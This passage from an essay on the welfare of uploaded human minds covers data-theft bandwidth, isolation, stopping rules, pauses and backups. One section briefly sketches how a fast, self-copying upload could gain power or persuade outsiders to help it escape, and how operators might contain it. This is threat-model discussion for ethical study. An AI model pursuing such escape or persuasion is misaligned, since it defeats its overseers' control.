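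But a conversation needs a much narrower connection than a theft. At the forum essay's central estimate of 2 petabytes, copying an upload over a video line that carries 5 megabits a second would take

(2 × 10¹⁵ × 8) ÷ (5 × 10⁶) = 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about a century. Over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second, it would take less than 19 days. So an operator has a good reason to keep an upload off fast networks and a poor reason to forbid video calls. A call isn't free of risk, since an attacker might use the line to break in and tamper with the machine. But isolation would do nothing to stop an employee with access to the storage, who might be the likelier thief.

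Security doesn't necessarily require secrecy about the technology either. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that openness makes emulation safer if the computers can be kept secure, and may make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour open methods and software. An open design would also let outsiders check that an upload's line to its lawyer worked.

### Would isolation make an upload less dangerous?

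An upload might also endanger other people. If it could think much faster than they do, copy itself and rewrite its own mind, it could become very powerful while having little contact with the people its decisions affected. It might damage its own values by accident, or power might corrupt it. A worried operator might then cut it off from outsiders to keep it from persuading one of them to help it escape.

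This danger seems small for the first uploads. They would probably run at or below human speed on hardware they didn't control, and nobody would have to give them the tools to edit themselves. Later uploads might be more dangerous.

An isolated upload would have fewer people to persuade, though it would still have to talk to the staff. But isolation might also give it more reason to do harm. Isolated prisoners are more hostile than other prisoners, and the loneliness loop could turn an upload against the few people it knew. Ziesche (2025), in *Vulnerable digital minds*, lists isolated minds among those needing special protection and warns that people could manipulate vulnerable minds into harming others. A stranger might manipulate a lonely upload in this way by offering to be its friend.

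Suppose isolation halves the chance that an upload gets an opportunity to do serious harm, but triples the chance that it would take one. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times what it was. Nobody knows the real figures, but an operator can avoid relying on them by limiting what the upload controls without limiting whom it talks to. For example, an upload can talk to its sister without being able to copy itself.

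Bradley and Saad add the moral objection that confining an innocent upload wrongs it, just as confining an innocent prisoner does. Its makers can hardly plead self-defence against a danger they knowingly created. The makers might instead say that treating the upload well would slow them down and let a less scrupulous company win. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasons this way, the companies will create the race they fear.

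### Damaged uploads and the right to human speed

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, which we would have a duty to take care of. He says it might be wrong to switch them off, and he isn't sure whether it would be right to store them while researchers tried to make a better version. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* covers a talk in which he described emulations that have rights but live lives "not worth experiencing", or that can't express their wishes. He asked when people should switch off such an emulation, and whether they should store it indefinitely instead.

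He left those questions open. Loneliness could be mistaken for damage, so before anyone decides that an upload's life isn't worth living, it seems sensible for the operator to give the upload good company for a few months and see whether it improves.

Sandberg also asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time, so that it can take a normal part in society. Operators would be tempted to refuse, since each hour of an upload's life costs less at higher speeds, and slow hardware might make the right impossible to honour. A more workable rule would forbid operators to run an upload faster than human speed without its agreement. The upload could still choose to speed up, for example to finish a book between calls.

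### Rules for stopping a run

Nobody seems to have published stopping rules for an upload, so the ones below are suggestions based on the evidence from prisons and crews. An operator should commit to them before the scan, because after spending tens of billions of dollars it will easily find reasons to carry on. Bradley and Saad also point out that a company has more incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering than to prevent suffering.

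A post on The Neuroethics Blog (2016) recommends halting work on human emulations if animal ones turn out badly, a rule that could apply before any human run begins. Monkeys are social enough that emulating them would be a useful test of loneliness, though they couldn't describe what was wrong.

A limit on how long an upload is left alone should count subjective days. Without a better standard, an operator could borrow the Mandela Rules' 15-day limit on solitary confinement. At k = 5, 15 subjective days pass in three outside days, so an upload would reach the limit over a long weekend without staff. Only a live conversation should reset the count, because an upload can't converse with a recorded message.

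The count of an upload's time alone must also include time that the upload can't remember. Suppose an operator runs an upload alone for 14 days, restores it from a backup made on the first day, and does this ten times. Each version would truthfully report less than 15 days alone, yet the operator would have imposed 140 days of isolation.

A rule based on symptoms needs a cut-off that rarely stops a run by accident. Suppose an upload fills in a questionnaire every week, and when it is well it still has a 5% chance of scoring above the cut-off. Over 52 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

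1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

Requiring two high scores in a row lowers the chance to about 11%, if the weeks are independent, but it also delays the response. An upload that is seriously unwell and scores above the cut-off 80% of the time would wait an average of 2.8 weeks for the rule to take effect, instead of 1.25. A request to die or a sudden break with reality should therefore bring help the same day, whatever the questionnaire score.

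When an upload crosses a threshold, the operator should first offer it more company, a slower speed or a change of surroundings. The Gizmodo article proposes a right not to be shut down against one's will. An automatic stop could violate that right, because a miserable upload may still want to go on living.

Someone outside the company should apply these rules. Ziesche proposes software that looks for unusual behaviour and a way for digital minds to alert the authorities themselves. Chomanski's doubts about officials apply to any such monitor, so it would be safer to have two, with separate funding. Either could order a short pause, but deleting an upload should require both monitors to agree, as well as the upload if it can express a view. An upload paused by mistake would lose some time with the people outside, but nobody can reverse a mistaken deletion without a backup.

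The upload should also be able to pause the run without giving a reason. Staff should introduce this as an ordinary convenience, because students in Orne and Scheibe's experiment felt worse when they had an emergency alarm. A paused upload can't wake itself, so it should leave instructions beforehand for when to wake it, such as "wake me when my sister is free, or in 30 days at the latest". If it asks never to be woken, the monitors should wake it at least once, in better conditions, to find out whether it still feels that way.

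### What a pause can and can't do

Unlike prisoners or polar crews, uploads can be paused. A pause stops distress immediately and gives engineers time to repair a faulty interface or look for companions for the upload.

But a pause doesn't treat loneliness. Unless something has changed, the upload wakes to the conditions that made it want to stop, and its friends have lived another month without it. It also can't complain while paused, which makes it more dependent on the operator. Saving it to storage would free the chips for other work, so a long pause would be cheaper than good care. The monitors could hold a month's computing costs in reserve, about $29 million at the essay's prices, so that the operator can afford to restart the upload.

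Backups raise a similar problem. Sandberg describes restoring an emulation from a backup as a "partial death", in which it loses only the memories formed since the backup. He thinks this may be less bad than ordinary death. Restoring a backup could spare an upload the memory of a terrible month, but somebody would still have lived through it. Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys the backups too.

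In principle, an operator could prevent solitude by pausing an upload whenever it had no visitor. With one hour-long call each week, every call would seem to the upload to begin the moment the last one ended. Computing would cost about 2 million dollars a year instead of 350 million, if the operator could rent out the chips the rest of the time. But the upload would never have any news of its own, and after 20 years of weekly calls it would have lived for about six weeks.
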